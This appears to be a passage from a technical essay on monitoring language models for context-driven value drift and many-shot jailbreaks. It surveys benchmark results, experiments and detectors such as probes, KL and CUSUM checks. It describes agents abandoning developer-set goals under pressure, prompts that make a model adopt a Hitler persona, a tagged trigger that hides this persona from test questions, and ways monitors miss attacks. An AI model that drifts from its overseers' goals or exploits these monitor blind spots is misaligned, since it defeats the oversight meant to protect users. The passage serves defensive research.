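If Bayes' rule happens to fit the curves but doesn't describe how models respond to text in general, forecasts from a fitted curve could still work, since they need only a regular curve. However, they would hold only for the model and kind of prompt that were measured. Li and colleagues' results show how much a change of format alone can matter.

Even if a model doesn't update like a Bayesian, a developer could still use a modified check for prior-data conflict, because how unusual a context is doesn't depend on how the model processes it. The developer would need to compare the context with real conversations, because text that the model generates may drift away from them. The check would show that a prompt was unusual, but not how strongly it affected the model.

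A developer can separately measure the context's effect as the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without it. They can then compare this with the divergences that ordinary contexts of the same length produce. Neither step requires the model to update like a Bayesian.

Power-scaling depends most on treating the model as Bayesian, because it needs a prior and a likelihood that the analyst can strengthen separately. Nobody can extract a language model's prior and raise it to a power, and including every shot twice may not double the evidence. A rougher test is to add or remove a few shots and measure how much the probabilities of the replies change. This would be informative even if the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule, because two contexts that give the same probability of refusal can differ greatly in how easily the next message changes it.

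## Do ordinary long contexts shift a model's values?

A developer who wants to compare a suspicious context with ordinary ones first has to know how much ordinary contexts change a model's behaviour. Several studies have found that behaviour can change without a jailbreak, but they measure different kinds of change, and only some of these are changes in values. For example, a model may start naming its favourite programming language, reverse its opinion on a moral dilemma, or neglect a goal from its instructions.

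### Coding sessions

ContextEcho, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, has 57 recorded sessions from 29 donors working with the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers ask each test question on a copy of the session, so the question can't affect anything later. The five main questions treat the model as a fellow programmer, for example by asking whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Another model scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual assistant manner). The *drift gap* is the average score after meaningless filler text minus the average score after the real session.

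On one session of 1,242 user turns, 22 models had gaps between −0.15 and +0.83, each averaged over 12 points in the session. A 23rd model, Kimi K2.6, had a gap of +1.00, but it was measured at only one point. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
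| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero doesn't always mean that a model is stable. Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept its usual manner in both conditions, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after filler, so the real session had little left to change. Newer models vary just as much. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, GPT-6 was close to zero and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

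Across the full set of sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. A shuffled session or an unrelated one shifted the answers by a similar amount. So the models seem to respond to the kind of conversation they are in, which a few pages can establish, rather than to a slow build-up of particular events. *Compaction*, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary to save space, made almost no difference. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03.

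A monitor that compared each turn with the previous one would therefore miss most of this shift. It would need to compare the model's behaviour with how it behaves in a fresh conversation, and it could do so early.

It would also need a more reliable measure than a single judge's scores. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over all 57 sessions was +0.165 when scored by the main judge. But when Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families, whether the average gap was positive depended on the judge. With every judge, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Scores like these can be used to rank models, but they are a poor basis for a fixed alarm threshold.

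It's also doubtful whether this counts as value drift. The models' answers about who they were hardly changed. The change was in how freely they talked about their preferences, experiences and relationship with the user. None of the 25 questions in the full set tests whether a model would do something harmful. Claude had written the assistant's side of the session that all 23 models read, so models from other companies may simply have picked up Claude's way of talking.

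### Opinions after debate and reading

Geng and colleagues asked questions closer to values. In debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of requests that one would accept and the other refuse. In a reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. They also gave the models small tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies an opinion of veganism. The table shows how often the models' opinions or actions changed.

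| Model | Opinion after debate | Action after debate | Opinion after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

When only one side tried to persuade the other, GPT-5 changed its opinion even more often, in up to 72.7% of cases. Web research had a weaker effect than reading, changing from 1.7% of opinions for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

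The debate figures probably overstate what happens in everyday use, because the researchers looked for questions on which models disagree. They also compared each answer with the one the model gave before seeing any text, not with an answer given after filler of the same length, so some of the changes could be due to chance or length alone. Chance and length can't fully explain the changes in the reading task, though, because the opinions tended to move towards the politics of the text the model had read.

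Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's opinions came early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A monitor that measured only opinions would show the drift levelling off while the model's behaviour was still changing. When models read conservative books, the shift grew as the text lengthened from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive books, it usually came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

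It was also hard to find the passages responsible. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question, and Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after conservative texts. A monitor that searched the context for arguments about gun control could easily miss a book that changes the model's answers on the subject. The book's general slant may cause the change, which would fit the idea that the model infers what sort of character would be speaking.

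### Goals that come from a prompt

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as *agents*, meaning that they carried out a task over many steps using software tools. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. The developer's instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but the model also received news articles and emails with arguments for pursuing profits instead. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how much less of the budget went to stocks that served the developer's goal than in a run without this pressure.

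With a plainly stated goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably, but they weren't enough in a harder test, in which the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more when the profit phase was longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

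Arike and colleagues tested whether the drift came from the length of the context or from the examples in it. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that an agent copies the pattern of its own earlier turns, so a long task can act like a many-shot prompt made of the agent's own replies. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

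Newer models pass the original pressure test, but most can still drift when they take over from a model that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tried except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently across the fund tests.

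Results also varied considerably between runs of the same model. Companies increasingly have agents take over each other's work, so a model that looks stable on its own could inherit a problem from the agent whose work it takes over.

After the longest handovers, most models correctly identified the current goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. A monitor that asked such an agent to state its goal would get the right answer. (In the 2025 experiments, the goals that agents stated did match their behaviour fairly well.)

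These scores measure drift from goals set in a prompt, which can conflict with what a model learned in training. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room. The agents were told to put insured patients first, then faced pressure to put the sickest first. An agent that "drifted" here may have been returning to its trained values. A monitor for value drift would have to treat this as the opposite of a jailbreak, even though both raise the drift score.

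### A character built from harmless facts

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *emergent misalignment*, a developer fine-tunes a model on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Weird generalisation* is a related effect in which the examples are harmless.

In a February 2026 LessWrong post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced weird generalisation with a prompt alone. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers in which an assistant gives true, innocuous details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as being born in Austria near the German border, without ever naming him. The model identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six of these facts, and almost always after 15.

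The researchers also asked unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The average score fell from about 92 to 53, though it is given as 20 to 30 after 32 facts elsewhere in the post. On a wider set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with the character, the average fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its score on the first set of questions stayed between 70 and 80.

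Here the change did grow with the evidence, following the same kind of S-shaped curve as in Bigelow and colleagues' work on belief dynamics. But no fixed number of examples would work as a warning threshold. GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after a single example based on the villain of the film *The Terminator*, while up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues think examples cause this shift only if they point to a character the model already knows well from pretraining.

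A filter that checks each message for harmful content would find nothing in these prompts, because the facts identify the character only in combination. A monitor that inserts its own test questions could also miss the change. In another experiment, the researchers put special tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then almost always claimed to be Hitler when a question had the tags, and stayed closer to an ordinary assistant when it didn't. A test question without the tags could therefore get a normal answer from a model that would behave very differently on the attacker's next message.

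### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they calculated the KL divergence of a model's next-token probabilities from those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. They tested three small or medium-sized open models on an eight-turn rewriting task, in which new requests increasingly conflicted with the original rules, and on simulated conversations with shop and airline customers. The divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily.

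To estimate the level, they related the change in divergence D from one turn to the next to its current value:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t+\text{noise},\qquad D^{*}=-\frac{a}{b}$$

The average change in divergence is zero at D\*. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D\* was 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a restoring force, because divergence tends to fall after it has been high.

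However, b would be negative even if nothing pulled the model back. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would still tend to be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. The fit therefore supports the claim that divergence didn't grow over these few turns, but it is weak evidence that anything would limit drift in a longer conversation.

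The researchers also restated the goal partway through to see whether this lowered the level. In the customer conversations, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, D\* fell to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. With reminders, the 8B model's b was −2.44, and the formula multiplies any distance from D\* by 1 + b, or −1.44, at every turn. The divergence would therefore swing more and more widely around 17.6 instead of settling there.

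The reference model, GPT-4.1, reads the same conversation, so text that moved both models in the same direction might not increase the divergence between them. Dongre and colleagues study context drift, where a model loses track of relevant information, which they distinguish from alignment drift, where it departs from its intended values.

The coding sessions are better evidence that some drift levels off, because they run for up to 2,484 user turns and use filler as a control. If drift levels off early, an alarm that triggers only if drift keeps growing may never go off, and the developer would have to decide whether the final level is acceptable.

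### Changed answers or changed values?

A model that gives a different answer may be playing a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this by getting models to play 15 historical characters, using instructions, biographical facts in the prompt and several kinds of fine-tuning. They had each model state something false that its character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible ether. Then they either objected that many experts disagree or asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

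Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on sample answers in character, defended its character's false claims only 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. A version with emergent misalignment defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. When the character came from instructions or facts in the prompt, the model was less committed to the claims than after fine-tuning, and its internal signals of what is true barely changed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar result for plain statements. Before any special training, a model treated false facts in its prompt as true only 9% of the time.

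So text in the context can change what a model says much more than what it treats as true. Role-play can still be harmful, because a character's instructions for building a weapon work just as well whether or not the model's values have changed. But the distinction matters for monitoring, because a simple challenge may make a role-playing model retract a claim.

A model that seems to change its values may also just be deferring to the user. When GPT-5 gives up its position after ten rounds of argument, it may have changed its view or may only be agreeing with the user. Checking its actions as well as its opinions helps a little to distinguish the two, but a deferential model might change both. Menon and colleagues tested deference separately by having the user directly contradict the developer's goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard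 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, yet in several of the other tests they drifted less than Qwen3-235B, which followed the developer more often. How often a model sides with the user is therefore a poor guide to how much it will drift.

A model can also lose track of something without any change in its preferences. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 simple ledger records. The model made no numbering errors without added text, but it lost count in all 20 runs when irrelevant text came before every record. It still handled individual records almost as well. In a separate test, Serval added 10 to the count partway through, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message included the correct count, the model recovered within two records.

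This suggests testing for forgetting by restating the instruction and seeing whether the behaviour returns. A successful reminder doesn't prove that the model had forgotten. Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder brought nearly every model back to its usual manner, but the reminder described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. A model that then denied having a favourite language could have been obeying the reminder. A failed reminder is more informative because it points to a cause other than forgetting, as does the behaviour of the fund managers that named the right goal but still kept the wrong stocks.

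## Which statistical check would fire, and when?

The three statistical checks for conflict between prior and data would flag the same prompt at different times because they measure different things. Box's check and its successors measure how surprising the data are under the prior, the divergence check measures how far belief has moved, and power-scaling measures how much the conclusion still depends on the prior.

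No published study appears to have tried any of the three checks on a language model's prompts. The closest research is on *knowledge conflicts*, in which a statement in the context contradicts something the model learned in training or another statement in the same context. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on contradictions within the context and found that they favoured whichever evidence came earlier. That work examines how models resolve contradictions but doesn't measure how unusual the contradictions are compared with ordinary text, which a prior-data check requires. Until someone runs the checks on real prompts, any forecast of when they would fire depends on assumed values.

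### Trust the prior, suspect the evidence

A statistician who finds a conflict usually suspects the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues designed their method to catch priors that an analyst set by accident, for example by accepting a software default.

A safety monitor should suspect the context rather than the trained behaviour, because the developer trained the refusal on purpose, while an unknown user supplied the context and may have made it up. Similarly, if a stranger hands the factory inspector a slip with nine "fault" readings, the inspector should find out who wrote it before scrapping the machine.

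The mathematics is the same in both cases. A p of 0.001 means that the prior and the data fit together badly, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Nott and colleagues think it may be better to treat such a p as a way of calibrating the size of a discrepancy than as a measure of evidence. A statistician might respond by widening the prior so that the data count for more, whereas a monitor would want the data to count for less, for example by having the model answer the last request again without the shots.

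A prior sensitivity check does not fire when the data outweigh the prior. This reassures a statistician who doubts the prior, but for a developer it means the prompt has overridden the model's trained refusal.

Suspecting the context is only a default, though. A shop's new returns policy, pasted into the prompt, can correctly contradict outdated training data. A monitor therefore needs separate evidence that the context is at fault, such as assistant turns that are missing from the company's records.

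### A worked example

Suppose the evidence from the shots grows as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with the values used earlier to illustrate the crossover point: a prior probability of 0.0001 that the assistant complies, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. After N shots, the log-odds of compliance are −9.21 + √N, and the probability p passes one half at 85 shots. All of these values are assumptions rather than measurements from a real model.

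To calculate surprise, assume also that a complying assistant would be certain to give N compliant answers in a row. A refusing assistant would then do so with probability e^(−√N). If the prior is right, the probability of such a run is

$$m(N)=0.0001+0.9999\,e^{-\sqrt N}$$

For prior sensitivity, raise the prior odds to a power slightly above 1, which multiplies the starting log-odds b = −9.21 by that power. The rate at which p changes is

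$$|b|\,p\,(1-p)$$

A value of 2.3 means that making the prior 1% stronger lowers p by about 2.3 percentage points. The last column gives the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior.

| Shots | Probability of the bad behaviour | Probability of such a run under the prior | Prior sensitivity | Divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.0036 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.23 | 0.0004 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
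| 85 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 9.2 |

The surprise check gives the earliest warning. With the alarm set at 0.05, the default in Penn's package for clinical trials, it would fire at the ninth shot, when the model would comply about once in 500 attempts. At 0.01, it would fire at the 22nd shot, when the model would comply about once in 100. The alarm then stays on, but an alarm set at 0.0001 would never fire, because the prior includes one complying assistant in 10,000 and this keeps the probability of the run just above 0.0001.

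Prior sensitivity peaks at the crossover and then falls close to zero. An alarm with a threshold of 1 would fire only from 53 to 124 shots. But a many-shot jailbreak can arrive in a single message, and a monitor that checked only the complete 256-shot prompt would measure 0.01 and raise no alarm. Adding or removing a few shots would not reveal the override either. The monitor would have to cut the prompt drastically, for instance to 64 shots, where p falls from 0.999 to 0.23.

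Likelihood sensitivity doesn't help here. On the same assumptions it is √N p(1 − p), which equals prior sensitivity at the crossover and has fallen to 0.02 by 256 shots. Both sensitivities are also close to zero when there are no shots. With the factory scales, more data kept narrowing the estimate, so the likelihood always had some effect. But once the answer to a yes-or-no question is nearly certain, more data can barely change it, so sensitivities near zero can mean either that nothing has happened or that the override is complete.

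The divergence rises slowly at first but then stays high. An alarm set at 1 nat would fire at 57 shots and remain on. Comparing the divergence with its expected size, as Nott and colleagues recommend, would make the alarm fire much sooner. If the prior were right, the divergence would average at most 0.001 nats, because on average data can't remove more uncertainty than the prior contains. At 32 shots it is 0.13 nats, more than 100 times that limit. In this example no other run of 32 answers would produce as large a divergence, so the calibrated check gives the same p-value as surprise, 0.0036.

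### Asking the same question with and without the context

On a real model, a monitor can measure the shift with a *probe*, a fixed question that the model answers once without the context and once after it. The monitor should ask the question in a copy of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the *persuasion score* of a context c for a question q as

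$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

where a runs over the possible answers. This is a KL divergence. If the probe asks whether the model would comply, and the baseline is its answer to the bare question, the score is the last column of the table. (In the formal definition the baseline is an average over contexts.) The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

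$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

Du and colleagues calculated both scores for six small open models from the Pythia family, using 122 kinds of factual question, such as what a country's official language is. For each kind, they wrote 600 contexts about 100 people, places or things, half of them invented. In every model, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question had higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't for at least 95% of the open questions. In one 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility scores were significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions. This fits the idea that more training on a subject produces a stronger prior, though the correlation between susceptibility and how often a fact appeared in the training data was only −0.23.

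A high score doesn't guarantee that the model has changed its answer. Du and colleagues compared contexts that made the model repeat their claim with contexts that left its answer unchanged. The successful contexts scored significantly higher for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. A safety monitor would probably rely on yes-or-no probes, because their answers are easy to read from the model's probabilities. The weaker result for yes-or-no questions is therefore a reason to test each probe before using it.

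Susceptibility is an average, so an alarm also requires a measure of how widely the scores vary. A monitor can compare the suspect conversation's score with those of ordinary conversations of the same length, as in Nott and colleagues' check. If three in 1,000 ordinary conversations moved the probe at least as far as the suspect one did, p would be 0.003.

However, the persuasion score has no direction. If a model answers "yes" half the time without the context, a rise to 90% and a fall to 10% both score 0.37 nats. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore introduced a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures movement towards a chosen distribution σ:

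$$\rho=W\big(p(\cdot\mid q),\sigma\big)-W\big(p(\cdot\mid c,q),\sigma\big)$$

W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance between the answers it moves between. In the simplest version, σ puts all its probability on one answer, and every other answer is a distance of 1 from it. The score is then the rise in that answer's probability, which ranges from −1 to 1. For ratings from 0 to 9, the distance can be the gap between two ratings, so moving from 2 to 7 counts for more than moving from 2 to 3.

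Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B between one and ten invented film reviews and asked it to rate the film. When there were few reviews, negative ones moved the rating further than positive ones. Extra positive reviews added slightly to the effect, but extra negative ones added almost nothing. The researchers then placed one negative review at different positions among nine positive ones. The negative review had an unusually strong effect at the start or the end, but this showed up only in the targeted score, not in the model's ratings.

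For a rare behaviour, the simple targeted score still rises late. At 32 shots in the worked example, it has risen by only 0.03 out of a possible 1, while the log-odds have moved by 5.7 nats, 61% of the way to the crossover. A monitor that can read the model's probabilities should probably track the log-odds of the forbidden answer. Otherwise it has to sample answers. If it used 20 independent probes, each with the probability of a bad answer shown in the table, it would get at least one bad answer 43% of the time at 32 shots and over 99% at 64.

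Both scores need a list of possible answers, and in practice both teams looked only at the probabilities of the next token, so free-text answers need another measure. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated characters, compares each answer with the one the character gave before the conversation began, using the *cosine distance* between numerical representations of the two texts. This distance may increase when an answer includes a new detail as well as when the character's values change. Ding and colleagues avoided that problem in one test by telling the model to output a single command with no introduction, so that a simple program could check whether the model had obeyed.

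### Which answers should stay fixed?

A monitor should check only the behaviours that a developer wants to hold in every context, such as refusing to help build a weapon or refusing to encourage suicide. It should ignore changes in tone, format, vocabulary and facts about a customer's business. Prompts are normally meant to change a model's answers, so a monitor that checked everything would fire constantly.

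Statisticians have a similar reason to narrow their checks. Nott and colleagues' version of their check for a single quantity leaves out changes in everything else. Kallioinen and colleagues advise analysts with complicated models to check the sensitivity of the quantities they care about, such as predictions, because individual parameters may be hard to interpret.

Raw divergence also exaggerates changes in weakly held preferences. Suppose a context adds 2 nats of evidence for each of two answers. A preference between programming languages rises from 50% to 88%, a divergence of 0.33 nats, while harmful compliance rises from 0.01% to 0.07%, a divergence of about 0.0008 nats. The harmless change scores nearly 400 times as high for the same evidence. If a monitor added up the divergences of many probes, the harmless changes would hide the rise in compliance.

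Susceptibility scores could help a developer choose probes. A probe whose result changes a lot in ordinary conversations would raise too many false alarms, however important its subject sounds. But low susceptibility isn't enough on its own. A model's answer about the capital of France may be just as stable as its refusals, and there would be little reason to block a novelist who wants the capital to be Lyon in a story.

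Some dispositions are hard to classify. A developer may want a model to withhold drug doses from anonymous users but give them to a hospital's staff. In that case, the rule about who gets the information is what should stay fixed. A probe would have to test a request from someone without permission, since the model's response to staff should change when the hospital's instructions are added.

### Surprise at replies the model did not write

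A many-shot jailbreak contains assistant turns that the target model supposedly wrote, and a monitor can check how well they fit that model. The model's *entropy* while reading those turns might help with this check. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when one token is almost certain. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the other models. Each model had its lowest entropy when reading its own replies.

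The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those of about 2 billion. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to text it did not write could support a defence against attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. They did not test many-shot prompts, and the models they compared were well behind the best available.

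Entropy measures uncertainty about what comes next. A closer match to Box's check would be the negative log-probability of each assistant turn, compared with its usual value for replies the model really wrote. The monitor should score each turn given only its own request. In the full context, the earlier shots make each further compliant answer less surprising, following the power law that Anil and colleagues describe, so the two-hundredth forged answer may look normal.

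Scoring the turns separately could also trigger the alarm earlier. The worked example gives later shots less weight because the model appears to, but a monitor doesn't have to. If every shot supplied a full nat of evidence, the probability of the run would fall below 0.01 at the fifth shot instead of the 22nd.

This check wouldn't detect the kind of drift seen with the distressed user, because the model wrote all its own replies in that conversation. It could also fire for innocent reasons, such as when a company switches models halfway through a conversation and the new model reads the old one's replies. A developer who keeps records of what each model wrote can identify forged turns more directly.

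### Adding up evidence turn by turn

A monitor that checks a conversation after every message needs a rule for when to stop and raise the alarm. Abraham Wald developed a standard one in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the observations, just as the inspector did, and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. If f is the acceptable rate of false alarms and g the acceptable rate of misses, the limits are approximately

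$$\ln\frac{1-g}{f}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{g}{1-f}$$

With f at 1% and g at 10%, the thresholds are 4.50 and −2.29. The inspector adds 1.10 for each "fault" reading and subtracts 1.10 for each "sound" one, and so would declare a fault after five "fault" readings in a row, or declare the machine sound after three "sound" readings in a row.

Conversations don't fit this test well, because an attack can begin after a long harmless opening. By then Wald's test would have declared the conversation safe and stopped. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a change partway through a sequence. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to find the point at which a model's reasoning becomes confident, and writes it as

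$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+Z_i),\qquad S_0=0$$

where Z is the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation. The alarm fires when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a harmless opening doesn't build up credit for an attacker to use later. If a machine breaks after 50 "sound" readings, a plain running total would need 55 "fault" readings to reach 4.5, while CUSUM would need five. In exchange, CUSUM never clears a conversation, and in a long enough one it will eventually give a false alarm.

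*STAR* (2026) uses a related method to try to detect hidden triggers that corrupt a model's reasoning. It applies CUSUM to shifts in token probabilities and treats the total as an estimate of a KL divergence.

CUSUM can also run within a single prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked for *adversarial suffixes*, program-optimised strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request to break a refusal. They used the entropy of the developer's standing instructions as a baseline and added up how far the entropy of the user's text rose above it. On Llama 2 7B, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 88% of the time. An overall measure of how improbable the text was did no better than chance. About 80% of the alarms went off inside the suffix, so the method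 also indicates where the attack begins.

This detector might miss a many-shot jailbreak. It flags a rise in entropy, but hundreds of similar questions and answers could make the text more predictable, which would lower entropy. A version for many-shot prompts would need to flag a fall as well, or add up the evidence for compliance from each shot.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect attacks that unfold over several turns. A small network estimates the risk at each turn from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, and the detector adds up how far the log-odds of that risk exceed their average in harmless conversations. When the evidence is unclear, it also simulates a few possible next turns. On three sets of attacks, it raised the alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, and it flagged 7% to 8% of harmless conversations on the same topics.

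Yan and colleagues then tested their method without CUSUM. On their main set of attacks, warnings came earlier, with an average lead of 1.49 turns instead of 1.11, but the share of harmless conversations flagged rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Accumulating evidence therefore delays warnings somewhat but prevents many false alarms. Those conversations averaged only about five turns, so the result shows little about slow drift.

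CUSUM adds up a score for each turn, so it cannot detect anything those scores miss. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test in which a CUSUM monitor missed 88% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the conversations without one.

### Detectors on 100-turn conversations

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four other change detectors on much longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 dialogues of 100 turns, in which they tracked things such as a budget or a warehouse's stock. Every turn had one correct answer, so the study measures accuracy, not refusals or values, but it does test whether this kind of monitoring can detect a gradual failure in a single conversation.

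Accuracy fell from about 0.6 at the start of a dialogue to roughly 0.1 after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full history, accuracy over the later turns was 0.65 to 0.71.

A company running such a model wouldn't know the correct answers, so Şenol looked for signals that don't depend on them. One was *stability*, the similarity of several replies to the same message. In GPT-4o-mini it rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The wrong answers were becoming more uniform, so a check for erratic replies would have registered an improvement. None of the signals gave a reliable early warning across the models.

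The detectors also lacked a good baseline, because they estimate it from a period before the change and here the decline began at the first turn. As with the coding sessions, the baseline has to come from outside the conversation.

Even with a good baseline, one conversation provides few data. Şenol derives the smallest drop δ that a simple test on the average of the last W turns can detect, pooling k conversations:

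$$\delta\ge\frac{z_{1-f}\,\sigma_0+z_{1-g}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{kW}}$$

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop, f and g are the false-alarm and miss rates as before, and each z is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. If accuracy starts at 0.8, with W = 20, f = 5% and g = 20%, one conversation is enough to detect a drop of about 0.24, and 18 pooled conversations are enough to detect a drop of about 0.05. In simulations of the actual detectors, a drop had to be about 0.5 to be detected reliably from one conversation.

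Refusals should be easier to monitor than accuracy. If a model normally complies with one harmful request in 10,000, it has only a 0.2% chance of complying even once in 20 probes, so a single failure is strong evidence that something has changed. Detecting a drop in accuracy takes many more failures if the model normally gets a fifth of its answers wrong. Pooling results across conversations suits a developer checking whether a new version of a model drifts, but it would dilute one user's attack among everyone else's harmless conversations.

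Şenol recommends comparing the model's answers with those it gives without the history, which amounts to using probes. Şenol tested one paired measure on shorter tasks: how often the model was still asking for information when a copy without its earlier replies was ready to answer. This measure predicted the copy's lead at the final turn only modestly better than chance and mostly detected a delay that had already begun. Şenol leaves comparing the answers themselves to future work.

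## Do internal activations show the shift before the reply?

A probe question reveals a shift only through the model's answers. A developer who runs the model can also read its activations, which the model computes for the whole prompt before it writes the first word of a reply. If the activations reflect something like the factory inspector's log-odds, they could change a lot while the model still refuses every time. Users of a commercial model can't see its activations, so most published measurements come from open models, which are smaller and older than the best ones.

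### Finding a direction by subtraction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. Researchers can find one by subtracting one average from another, as Bigelow and colleagues did for steering. Let μ_A be the average when a model acts as its ordinary assistant and μ_R the average when it plays other characters. The direction v, and the score s of any activation h, are then

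$$v=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_R}{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_R\rVert},\qquad s(h)=\langle h,v\rangle$$

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The angle brackets mean multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. The score is called the *projection* of h onto v.

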